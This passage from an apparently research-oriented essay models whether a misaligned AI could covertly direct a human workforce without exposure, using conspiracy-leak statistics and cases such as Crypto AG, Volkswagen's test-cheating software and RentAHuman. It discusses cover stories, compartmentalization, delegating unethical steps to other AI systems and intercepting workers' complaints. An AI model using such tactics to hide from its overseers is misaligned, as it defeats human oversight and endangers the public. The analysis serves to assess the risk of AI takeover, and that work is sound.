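chance of failure = 1 − exp(−∫ hazard dt), from 0 to t

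The curve for the shrinking group now rises until it levels off at about 30%. The results for a constant N, on which Grimes had based his conclusions, did not change.

The corrected version is more useful for a workforce, where the number of people who know a secret tends to grow because employees who leave still know it. Oak Ridge's operating staff turned over at 6.6% a month. At that rate, a factory with 5,000 jobs would have employed almost 13,000 people after two years. If all of them knew the secret, and former employees were as likely to reveal it as current ones, the chance of a leak would be 7% rather than 4%.

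Even after the correction, Grimes's formula has a problem. Its hazard is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the formula therefore gives any secret at least a 37% chance of surviving the first year, however many people know it. The result also depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, converted p to a weekly figure and found that a plot among 2.1 million telecom employees would have an even chance of failing within 5 weeks. With p left as a yearly figure, the formula gives 36 weeks. The two versions agree almost exactly for 5,000 people, so this matters only for very large groups.

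### Seventy-five small leaks

Robbins argued that people give secrets away more often than Grimes's number implies. The Manhattan Project's records allow a rough estimate of how often people let something slip, and it supports him.

The Army began counting leak cases in September 1943, according to FAS. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Raymond Batvinis, 2014) excerpts a New York Times article in which the count runs through 1945. The Army issued its report in December 1945, so the count covered at most 28 months. Employment was below its peak for most of that time and, as Wellerstein shows, dropped quickly from September 1945. If employment averaged about 86,000, the project used about 200,000 person-years of work, where a person-year is one person working for one year.

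That gives 0.75 leak cases per 100 person-years. A workforce of 5,000 people employed for two years would produce about 75 of them.

This is only an illustration. The person-years are an estimate, but the rate is not very sensitive to them. Even if employment had stayed at its peak throughout, the rate would still be about 0.5. The count of cases is less reliable, partly because it includes people, such as the preachers, who had never worked for the project.

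The cases also varied widely in seriousness. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* describes a potentially serious one from the fall of 1944. An engineer on his way to Oak Ridge stopped at Penn Station in New York to call his wife, then headed for his train without the highly secret file he had been carrying. A security agent found the file at the information booth, and the engineer's company fired him.

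The leak rate is nearly 1,900 times Grimes's p. If both numbers applied to the same workforce, only about one leak in 1,900 would lead to exposure. The ratio is unreliable because the numbers come from very different organizations, but it shows how much the argument depends on what happens after somebody talks.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that usually very little happens after someone leaks, and he finds evidence in Grimes's own examples. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein reported that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers covered it and Congress took an interest, but the program continued. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm without much effect, while Snowden succeeded because he brought proof.

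In the Tuskegee case, too, Buxtun tried repeatedly to stop the study before anyone listened. A group of Black professionals, including Public Health Service employees, wrote an editorial denouncing the study and sent it to the New York Times and the Washington Post, but this had no effect.

Hagen also cites alleged confessions about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King. These are much weaker evidence, since people may have ignored them because they were false. But false confessions make true ones harder to recognize. Someone who told the police that an AI secretly ran the local robot factory would have the same trouble being believed.

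### The secrets missing from the sample

Grimes picked scandals that had already come out, so he left out every secret that lasted. Robbins and Hagen both object to this. If ten programs the size of PRISM had each run for six years and only one had become public, Grimes would still get a p of about 4 in a million from that one alone, but about 0.6 in a million from all ten.

Nobody can correct for this properly, because nobody can count the secrets that people are still keeping. Hagen takes this point from another philosopher, David Coady, who notes that no one can give examples of such secrets, however many exist. Hagen concludes that we don't know whether conspiracies tend to fail. He grants that a larger conspiracy is more prone to exposure than a smaller one if other things are equal, but he thinks they seldom are.

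Grimes anticipated part of this in the 2016 paper. He wrote that using exposed conspiracies might make p too high, but he thought his generous head counts more than made up for it. He added that even small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly, but this is a poor reply because Watergate is also an exposed conspiracy. The head counts are a better reply because they push p down, while the choice of cases pushes it up. Without knowing the size of either error, it's impossible to say which is larger.

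Chris Bauch, the journal editor who handled the paper, defended it in the thread nmrqip had started. He wrote that no estimates of p had existed before, and that three were better than none. The economist Richard Tol answered that three were too few to support any conclusion. Bauch is right that the formula gives people something definite to argue about, but it doesn't settle much, because its estimate of a 5,000-person project's chance of failure can move from 4% to 76%.

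Hagen also disputes when the Tuskegee secret began. Grimes counts from 1947, arguing that the study became unethical once penicillin was available. Hagen points out that the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the secret lasted forty years and p for that scandal falls to 2.6 in a million. He calls this a simple proof that Grimes's analysis is invalid, because a secret that lasted forty years among 6,700 people shows that other secrets could last as long.

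That goes too far, because Grimes's formula gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for forty years. The case does count against his more confident statement that a conspiracy of a few thousand would fail within decades. It is also an odd example of secrecy for either side to use, since the doctors kept the truth from the patients but published their results in medical journals throughout.

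Coady argues that conspiracies can succeed even if most eventually come out, because many need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. Hagen's example is the propaganda campaign for the Iraq war, which fairly mainstream sources now accept was a conspiracy, but too late for it to matter. Karnofsky's AI headquarters would also need only temporary secrecy. At Grimes's p, 5,000 people have an 18% chance of giving a secret away over ten years, but about a 2% chance over one year. How long the AI needs secrecy is therefore as important as how many people it employs, and we can't learn how long that is from the history of exposed scandals.

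### Knowers and observers

Grimes's N is the number of people with adequate knowledge of the deception. Most of the conspiracies he examines look hopeless because he thinks thousands of scientists would have to know about them. In a project run by an AI, N might be close to zero. Karnofsky's scenario includes some human allies, but the paid workers could all be unaware of the deception.

With N at zero, the formula gives no chance of failure at any time. That can't be right, because people sometimes find out secrets that nobody told them.

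Grimes answers a version of this objection in the 2021 paper, where he considers a conspiracy so compartmentalized that most members of the organization know nothing about it. He argues that this idea "fails utterly" for medicine and science, because researchers check each other's claims and would discover the fraud. Even if he is right about vaccines, his argument doesn't apply to a robot assembly line, because independent laboratories don't try to replicate one to find out who owns it.

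The three scandals Grimes used are more helpful here than his formula. M Dentith, a philosopher whom Hagen quotes, points out that none of the people who exposed them were conspirators. Whitehurst found fraud he had taken no part in, and Buxtun learned about the Tuskegee study through his job. Dentith counts this against Grimes, who meant to measure how often conspirators talk. Hagen replies that all three still worked inside the institutions and had a better chance than outsiders of noticing something. An AI's employees would have much the same advantage.

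A better model for this subject therefore has two groups. Let K be the number of knowers, people who know the real purpose or director. Let M be the number of observers, who see some part of the project but have a false account of it or none. Observers include the workers, and also suppliers, neighbors, bank staff and inspectors, whom Grimes leaves out because he considers only leaks from within. Each knower causes exposure at a yearly rate p, and each observer at a yearly rate q. Then:

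chance of exposure by year t = 1 − exp(−(pK + qM) × t)

Adding the rates also removes the ceiling in Grimes's version, so the unit of time no longer matters. Strictly, the AI knows the secret too and could reveal itself by mistake, and that risk would need a separate term.

To cause exposure, an observer has to work out the truth, report it to someone with the power to act, and be believed. So q is the product of the chances of these three steps. If 1 observer in 100 worked out the truth each year, 1 in 10 of those reported it, and the authorities believed 1 report in 100, q would be 1 in 100,000.

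These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured q for any workforce, but they show how sensitive the result is to q. With 5,000 observers, no knowers and two years, the chance of exposure is 1% if q is 1 in a million, about 10% if it is 1 in 100,000, and 63% if it is 1 in 10,000. Adding ten human allies would raise that chance by only about half a percentage point over the two years, even if they leaked at the FBI scandal's rate, the highest of Grimes's three.

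The Manhattan Project offers a rough upper limit on the rate of exposure. Its roughly 200,000 person-years produced no exposure to anyone who both could and would have stopped it. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of an event that has not happened yet is probably below three divided by the number of opportunities. This gives a limit of 1.5 exposures per 100,000 person-years, for knowers and observers together. At that limit, 5,000 people would have up to a 14% chance of exposure in two years.

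This calculation has the opposite bias to Grimes's. He chose secrets that came out, whereas people cite the Manhattan Project because it largely stayed hidden from its enemies. The project also had press censors and agents who followed up every leak they heard about, so q might be much higher for an ordinary company.

The formula also assumes that observers succeed or fail independently, which they would not, because thousands of workers would hear the same cover story. A good story could fool nearly all of them, but many would notice an obvious hole at once. Suppose one project in ten had a q of 1 in 10,000 and the other nine had a q of zero. The average q would be 1 in 100,000, as in the example above, but the average chance of exposure would be about 6% instead of 10%, because all the risk would fall on the one project with the bad story.

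One of the Army's leak cases shows how an observer could guess the secret. At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when the United States would use the atomic bomb, and said several thousand people were working on it in Tennessee. According to Gizmodo, he told investigators that nobody had given him the secret. He had heard a lecture on atomic power at Harvard in 1942 and read speculative articles in technical magazines. He also knew about a great secret project in Tennessee, as he thought anyone who traveled for the government did, and had assumed the two were connected.

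## Do workers work out what their job is for, and do they refuse?

To expose a misaligned AI, a worker has to notice something odd, infer what the project is for or who directs it, object to that, and tell someone able to act. Many people stop partway. The man who quit Oak Ridge because its smokestacks never smoked had noticed something odd but left without working out what it meant. The naval lieutenant at the dinner party had guessed what Oak Ridge was for, but he presumably wanted the bomb to work, so he had no reason to try to stop it.

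The observers' yearly rate of exposure, q, depends on how often people complete all four steps. The histories of companies that deceived their employees or relied on their silence show where people tend to stop.

### The engineers at Crypto AG

Workers at Oak Ridge at least knew that they were working for their own government. The staff of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, were wrong for decades about who owned their company. More than 120 countries bought its machines to encrypt the messages of their diplomats, soldiers and spies. The Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020) revealed that the CIA had secretly owned the company, at first in partnership with the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

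The two agencies bought Crypto AG in 1970 for about $5.75 million. According to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the Post's investigation, a Liechtenstein law firm hid the purchase using a series of shell companies and bearer shares, which don't name their owner. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

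The company made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. A weakened machine produced a stream of characters that looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern.

By the mid-1970s Crypto AG had more than 250 employees. They earned good salaries and could use a small sailboat on Lake Zug, and most of them had little reason to wonder who owned the company. Executives let the engineers believe that the algorithms they received from outside came from Siemens, the German electronics company, which advised Crypto AG. This cover story didn't explain why the algorithms had such obvious flaws, or why managers kept stopping the engineers from fixing them.

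Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed some of the weak machines anyway. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, he repaired one in 1974 after Austria and Yugoslavia had found its weakness. In late 1976 the NSA discovered that he had also improved a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army, whose messages the agency could no longer read. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, knew who the owners were and fired Frutiger in March 1977. The firing angered the CIA and the NSA, which thought a resentful former employee would be more dangerous than one on the payroll.

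*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services (GPDel), describes how Crypto AG's former head of research and development approached the federal police in 1977 through senior army officers he knew from his military service. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it deliberately weaken machines for export. He was right about both, and the people he told could have acted on it.

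The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in April 1979 the office recommended getting a suspect machine from abroad. This took so long that the head of the federal police shelved the criminal investigation in March 1980. The signals office got a machine in 1982. A year later, it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user manual. It then turned to the security of Switzerland's own machines and had no staff to spare for the police's question.

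According to the CIA's internal history, Frutiger "figured out" the secret. But in February 2020, he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known about the operation, had cooperated with the CIA and the NSA, and had left by choice because his conscience troubled him. If his version is correct, his case is weaker evidence that an unwitting employee can identify a hidden employer.

Other engineers worked out part of the truth. After Egypt complained about one machine, Jürg Spörndli redesigned its algorithm in 1978 and made it unbreakable, but the Egyptians received a weaker version from the NSA instead. In February 1979, he found that anyone who had 100 characters of a message in both plain and encrypted form could break the company's most important line of machines. He told the Post that the algorithms "always looked fishy."

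Wagner hired another gifted engineer, Mengia Caflisch, in 1978, and NSA officials immediately complained that she was "too bright to remain unwitting." She soon designed an algorithm so strong that they feared they couldn't read it. The factory had built fifty machines with her design before executives noticed. The executives sold those machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments, and put the weak algorithm into the rest.

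Wagner found decisions like this hard to defend. He once told a few of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted." They took this to mean that the German government was restricting it, and the explanation seems to have calmed them. It may have worked because it was partly true. People who notice something wrong want to know why, and they may stop looking once they have a reason they can accept.

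The agencies did not assume this would last. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, and made him the company's scientific adviser. The weaknesses he designed into its encryption were harder to find, and few engineers felt able to argue with someone of his reputation.

Spörndli stayed at Crypto AG for 16 years, and Caflisch left in 1995. Both partly understood what their work was for. Spörndli sometimes told himself that it might be good if the United States knew what dictators were planning, which he now calls "a cheap self-excuse." Caflisch recalled, "Either you had to leave or you had to accept it."

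### From rumor to proof

Hans Bühler, a salesman who had never noticed anything wrong with the machines, did more than any other employee to make the suspicions public. Iran arrested him during a business trip in March 1992 and held him for nine months, until Crypto AG paid $1 million for his release. The BND secretly supplied the money. Bühler came home suspecting that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did. The company fired him in March 1993, and he got in touch with Frutiger. A year later, he said on Swiss television that the BND was behind Crypto AG.

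The federal police investigated again. According to GPDel, they questioned Bühler and 20 other people, including current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any tampering, and the rest had only heard rumors. The head of the police wrote that the witnesses had been unable or unwilling to say anything specific about German or American influence. His officers traced the ownership to a foundation in Liechtenstein, but they closed the case in May 1995 without finding out who the owners were.

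Another part of the Swiss government, the foreign intelligence service, already knew. From the autumn of 1993, it had reliable information that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service kept this from its ministers and collected technical details so that it could break the machines' encryption itself. When a worker reports a hidden employer to the authorities, the outcome therefore also depends on which authority hears the report and whether it would rather use the secret than expose it.

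The Baltimore Sun described parts of the NSA's relationship with Crypto AG in 1995. At least six countries canceled or suspended their contracts in these years, but Iran resumed buying the machines almost immediately. The CIA bought out the BND in 1994 and kept the company until 2018. Solid public proof of the ownership came only in February 2020, almost fifty years after the purchase and 43 years after the former research chief went to the police. The proof came from internal CIA and BND histories, reported on by the Post and the broadcasters ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland.

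Crypto AG shows that a company can be secretly controlled for decades even when some of its staff suspect it and one of them correctly reports it. The company had advantages that a misaligned AI would lack, including two intelligence agencies willing to rescue it and a third that kept quiet. But the greatest threat to the secret came from the engineers who could tell a good algorithm from a bad one, and the agencies needed them to develop machines that customers would buy. An AI could do this work itself, as it could the work done at Los Alamos.

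Discovery by customers would be harder to avoid. Italy, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Argentina all found weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines, and nobody has proved that a whistleblower helped them. Companies that bought robots with hidden back doors could likewise examine them.

### Petitions at Google

In March 2018, the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department develop AI to analyze drone footage, under a program called Project Maven. According to Slashdot's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, which quotes Gizmodo's later reporting, many employees learned about the project when the public did, so they did not have to work out its purpose themselves.

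They objected quickly. A petition asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology." More than 3,000 employees had signed by April, according to Fortune (2018). Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported that by mid-May nearly 4,000 had signed and about a dozen had resigned, the first known mass resignations over one of Google's business decisions. One of those who resigned had already complained internally and decided that leaving was the strongest statement available, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*.

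Two weeks later, after meeting with employees, Google announced that it would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019. It also promised to adopt ethical principles for its use of AI, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 5% signed and about one in 7,000 resigned. Their protest was enough to change the company's plans, but it did not end the existing contract early.

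Google's other controversial project that year, Dragonfly, was a search engine for China that would have censored results to satisfy the Chinese government. Google kept it secret from all but a few hundred employees until August 2018, when the news site The Intercept published details from leaked documents. Its source had moral objections to the project. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information they needed to make ethical decisions about their work. A handful resigned, including Jack Poulson, a research scientist. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

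At least one of the people who knew about Dragonfly had gone through the first three steps long before the public heard of it. Workers who didn't know about it couldn't take even the first step until the project leaked, and then they objected within weeks. Compartmentalization had kept most of the potential objectors from learning about the project.

Employees had less success in 2026, when Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, with the number later rising to about a thousand. Google kept the deal and told staff it was proud to work with the military. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, said many colleagues still hadn't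 heard of the contract because the company had never clearly announced it.

Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, gave the reporter two explanations for the weaker response. Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder for employees to organize, and layoffs had left them with less bargaining power. Workers in a misaligned AI's factory would probably have even less bargaining power. But it would be enough for one of them to convince somebody outside, whereas Google's staff were trying to change their employer's mind.

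### Silence at Volkswagen

Employees can also know what is wrong and say nothing. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that its engineers had begun designing software in 2006 to cheat emissions tests. The software detected when a diesel car was being tested and turned up its pollution controls, then turned them down on the road. Volkswagen installed it in about 11 million cars.

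Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software early on. The company admitted that a manager overruled them in 2006 and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Nobody inside seems to have given regulators a clear account of the software for the next nine years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and published their results in 2014. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told Californian regulators about the software against supervisors' instructions, and the US government made the cheating public that September.

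How many people knew is still unclear. As the investigation closed in, about forty employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, which suggests that dozens of people at least understood there was something to hide. Some had objected to their managers, but for years none of them acted successfully on what they knew.

Volkswagen's engineers had reasons to stay silent that an unwitting worker would not have. They had helped to write or approve the software, so reporting it could have meant reporting themselves. The harm was also spread thinly over millions of people who would never know its source. Somebody who learned that an AI was preparing to take over the world would have much more reason to speak up. But a worker is more likely to suspect something smaller, such as tax evasion or an owner with a criminal record, and may decide it isn't worth losing a job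 over.

### Thirty people who spoke up

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. They gave a range where the evidence left some cases unclear.

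The typical whistleblower in the study was a well-educated man in his mid-forties at a large organization. At least 90% were insiders, and about 80% of these were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of the whistleblowers also understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The study therefore provides little evidence about assembly-line workers who have only a vague suspicion. A misaligned AI could also do much of middle managers' work itself, leaving fewer people in the positions most of these whistleblowers held.

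Moral concern motivated at least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. People like to give noble reasons for what they did, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at the incentives of colleagues who had kept quiet. Many whistleblowers also had other motives. At least a third held a grudge, and 27% had some prospect of financial gain.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unfair dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

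At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Half first went to somebody inside the organization, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Internal reporting would be a particular problem for employees of a misaligned AI, because their complaints could go straight to the AI. The AI might then fire them, promote them or offer a reassuring explanation, as Wagner did at Crypto AG.

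None of this shows how many people stay silent, because everyone in the sample spoke up, and did so successfully enough to become well known. The sample could look the same whether one in two people who knew about the wrongdoing reported it or one in two hundred did. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and they also think their sample underrepresents anonymous whistleblowers, who made up only 13% of it, because anonymous people are less likely to become famous.

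Beri and Baker want governments to set up an office that collects reports of AI rule violations. Their main model is the whistleblower program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The program pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and it recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker recommend similar rewards for reporting AI violations, along with protection from retaliation, a way to report anonymously, and advice for people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

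Advice might be the most useful of these for an unwitting worker. Someone who has never met anyone who has met the owner has no violation to report, but an adviser who had heard the same thing from three other employees might start to wonder why.

Such an office would still have to pick out a correct report about a secret AI employer from thousands of others. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, about one for every 530 tips. That rate doesn't measure how many tips were true, because awards often come years later and many useful tips never earn one. Critics of the program say only 30 to 50 employees sort through the tips.

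### Taking orders from an AI

Lee hoped that people would refuse to take orders from an AI through an earpiece. There is some experimental support for this when the orders are plainly wrong. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, to measure how far people complied with unethical instructions from either a human or an AI supervisor. Participants consistently complied less with the AI, including in the last experiment, which gave them a financial incentive.

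Lanz and colleagues found that part of the difference came from how much people thought their supervisor could think and feel. This suggests that people might obey a more humanlike AI more readily. The effect also depended on a person's age and general tendency to comply. Many people in 2026 have far more experience with capable AI systems than the participants had, and nobody knows whether that has made them more or less obedient.

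Participants in an experiment lose very little by refusing an instruction, while workers may lose their jobs, so the results may exaggerate how much resistance an AI employer would meet. But employees can talk to each other and find out that they share doubts, as Google employees did.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarizes other experiments, in which people asked human or machine agents to do tasks for them. In one task, the agents reported die rolls and could cheat. Several language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Newer models may behave differently. But if a misaligned AI could get other AI systems to do the parts of a job that people would refuse, its human workers might never receive an instruction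 that looked wrong.

The main difficulty in applying Lanz and colleagues' results to a hidden workforce is that their participants could see that the instruction was unethical and that an AI had given it. A worker who fits motors into robot arms sees neither, because the instruction to tighten a bolt is harmless in itself and the voice in the earpiece could be a human manager's.

The experiments don't show that workers would refuse ordinary work if they knew their supervisor was an AI. Delivery drivers and warehouse staff already follow routes and targets that an algorithm sets, knowing that a company is behind it. An honest company could use an AI foreman too, so workers couldn't tell from the foreman alone that anything was wrong. They would need some reason to ask who had put the AI in charge.

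## Can strangers hired online be kept from knowing whom they serve?

An employee who sees the same workplace every day may eventually start to wonder about the owner, but someone who does one job for a stranger has far fewer clues. Spies and criminals have long paid strangers for small jobs, and some of the resulting court cases made it clearer how much the recruits had known. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a payment card, now hire strangers too.

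### Fires for hire

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of paying strangers, often through the messaging app Telegram, to film railways, paint slogans and set fires. Russia denies it. By December 2025 the Associated Press had counted 145 incidents of sabotage and other disruption that Western officials blamed on Russia.

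In an early case, a Polish court convicted fourteen people in December 2023 of preparing sabotage for Russia. Members of the group had put up leaflets and hidden cameras beside railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine. One of them, a Ukrainian in his twenties, later told reporters he had needed the money and that the tasks had seemed too small to do any harm.

The people involved in a March 2024 fire at a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine knew different amounts about the plot. Dylan Earl, an Englishman who organized the fire remotely, knew he was working for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. A jury convicted three other men of arson and acquitted the driver, who denied knowing about the plan. Investigators had recovered Earl's messages to his Russian contact, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

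A month later, a Lithuanian court sentenced a Ukrainian to three years and four months for leaving a firebomb in an IKEA store in Vilnius when he was seventeen. Prosecutors said his contacts had promised him €10,000 and a BMW. He must have known he was committing arson, but he didn't need to know who wanted the fire or why.

In all three cases, the client mainly hid who was directing the work. Many of the recruits understood that they were doing something illegal and did it for the money, which makes them semi-witting at best. A misaligned AI could find such people, but they would be a poor choice for a project that has to stay unnoticed, because they already know they have something to report to the police.

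These cases can't be used to calculate how often such recruits get caught. The Associated Press counted incidents, so its total leaves out people who took the money and did nothing, people who refused and kept quiet, and any arson that investigators mistook for an electrical fire. Convictions are an even worse guide, because they come only from cases in which the police identified a suspect.

### A prank at the airport

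The two women who killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, may have been wrong about the purpose of their job as well as the client. On February 13, 2017, Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show, and that they had played similar pranks on other people before.

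Police identified the two women from security cameras and arrested both within three days. They found Huong back at the same airport terminal, and her lawyers took her return as a sign that she had no idea what she had done. But prosecutors pointed out that both women had hurried off to wash their hands. The four North Korean men whom prosecutors accused of planning the killing had left Malaysia within hours of it.

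In March 2019, prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge the next month and went home in May. The trial therefore ended without a verdict on whether the two women had believed the story about the show.

If they did believe it, the cover story lasted until they learned that a man had died, and by then it no longer mattered to the people who had hired them. A cover story for a robot factory would have to last through months of construction and then production. But the police in Malaysia could start from a body and hours of video, and the police in London from a burned warehouse. Investigators would have no such crime to start from if a factory appeared to make ordinary robots.

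### Other people's money

Money mules are the most common type of people who work for hidden clients. A mule receives stolen money in a personal bank account and passes it on, so the victim's transfer doesn't name the thief. The FBI sorts mules by how much they know. Some have no idea they are part of a crime, some ignore obvious warning signs, and others knowingly take part.

In 2023, a six-month police operation coordinated by Europol, the European Union's police agency, identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, and police arrested 1,013 people. They identified about 23 mules for every recruiter, as one would expect if the people at the edge of a scheme are easy to find and the people directing it are not. But each recruiter also needs many mules, which could also explain the ratio.

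Banks supplied much of the information, because a mule's account tends to show large sums arriving and leaving quickly. Investigators could therefore discover the scheme even if every mule believed the cover story. The figures don't show how many mules escaped notice, or how many of the 10,759 were truly unaware. People facing prosecution have good reason to say they knew nothing, as the women in Kuala Lumpur did.

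### Renting a human

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise paid tasks and choose people to do them. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring beer after it noticed supplies were low. Other ads offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play badminton.

People signed up much faster than work appeared. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, the founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims to have reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Semafor, citing WIRED, put the number of job ads at more than 11,000. But Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every publicly visible listing on February 20 for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* and found 303.

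The site's homepage showed 12,049 that day, exactly the total number of workers wanted across the 303 listings. A single listing could be for 500 people to follow a social media account. The earlier figure of 11,000 probably also counted places for workers rather than listings. The site had 539,000 registered people, about 45 for each place, and clients had filled almost none of the places.

In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work on the site for two days and earning nothing. One client accepted him almost immediately for a job delivering flowers. According to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, he then learned that the job was a publicity stunt for an AI startup, felt "a bit hoodwinked" and stopped answering. By the next day, the agent had sent him ten more messages, some half an hour apart, and it later wrote to his work email. His last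 job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, also fell through.

The reporter found out what the flower delivery was for, quit the job and later told the public. He had more reason to do this than most people because he was being paid to write about the site. But like anyone who takes a small job from a stranger, he had almost nothing to lose by quitting.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks listed on RentAHuman and a similar site on May 31. The tasks' status pages marked 404 of them as canceled. Fewer than half of the 779 required anyone to do anything in the physical world. The similar site had only one listing, and a third site had none. When YeckehZaare checked the two smaller sites again in August, they had four listings between them.

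*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that by October Liteplo was describing the jobs as basic, because the company was concentrating on tasks that anyone could do. In early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries but didn't give the number of completed jobs. Without that number, we can't tell how many people have worked for an AI through the site or how often they finished their tasks.

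### Who is the client?

Workers on RentAHuman can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings were posted through connections meant for software. The site labeled nearly all its clients "human", including those behind all 99. Some of those clients may well have been human, since a person can also use a software connection. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but doesn't show who started it.

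The site's labels had changed by May, when 72 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings labeled the client an agent or bot and 676 labeled the client a human. Users or the site supply these labels, and outsiders can't check them. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

That October, somebody stood in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The client was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site and paid $70. In Porto, somebody earned €9 by walking in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. They accepted the job even though the listing gave no reason for it.

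An errand like the one in Porto hides its purpose very well, because ten minutes of walking reveals almost nothing about why anyone would pay for it. It's also harmless, so the person doing it has little reason to care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 legal paper, argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through people they hire this way. The argument depends on workers seeing only their own part.

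Simple checks can catch some of the bad listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to detect things like requests to create accounts in bulk, and tested them on the February listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, and two people who had read them all judged 51 of those to be abusive. Rules like these work when the ad itself asks for something suspicious, so they would not flag an ad for a welder.

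Remote clients also leave more evidence than a boss on site, because they can't inspect the work in person. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of the tasks asked for a photo, 27% for a video and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. Of the tasks whose named client was an agent or bot, 75% asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of tasks from humans. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis, because all the agent listings came from only 20 client names. If it holds up, an AI that supervised a workforce remotely would leave thousands of workers with pictures on their phones of what they had built.

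Some people don't seem to mind an AI client. One listing in February offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, including screw positions and camera holes. It was written as if by an AI and gave the reason "I need a body." Thirty-one people applied, though they may have taken it for a joke. Mehta and Deshkumar think an agent probably wrote the ad by itself, but they can't rule out a person behind the account.

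### An AI that hired shop assistants

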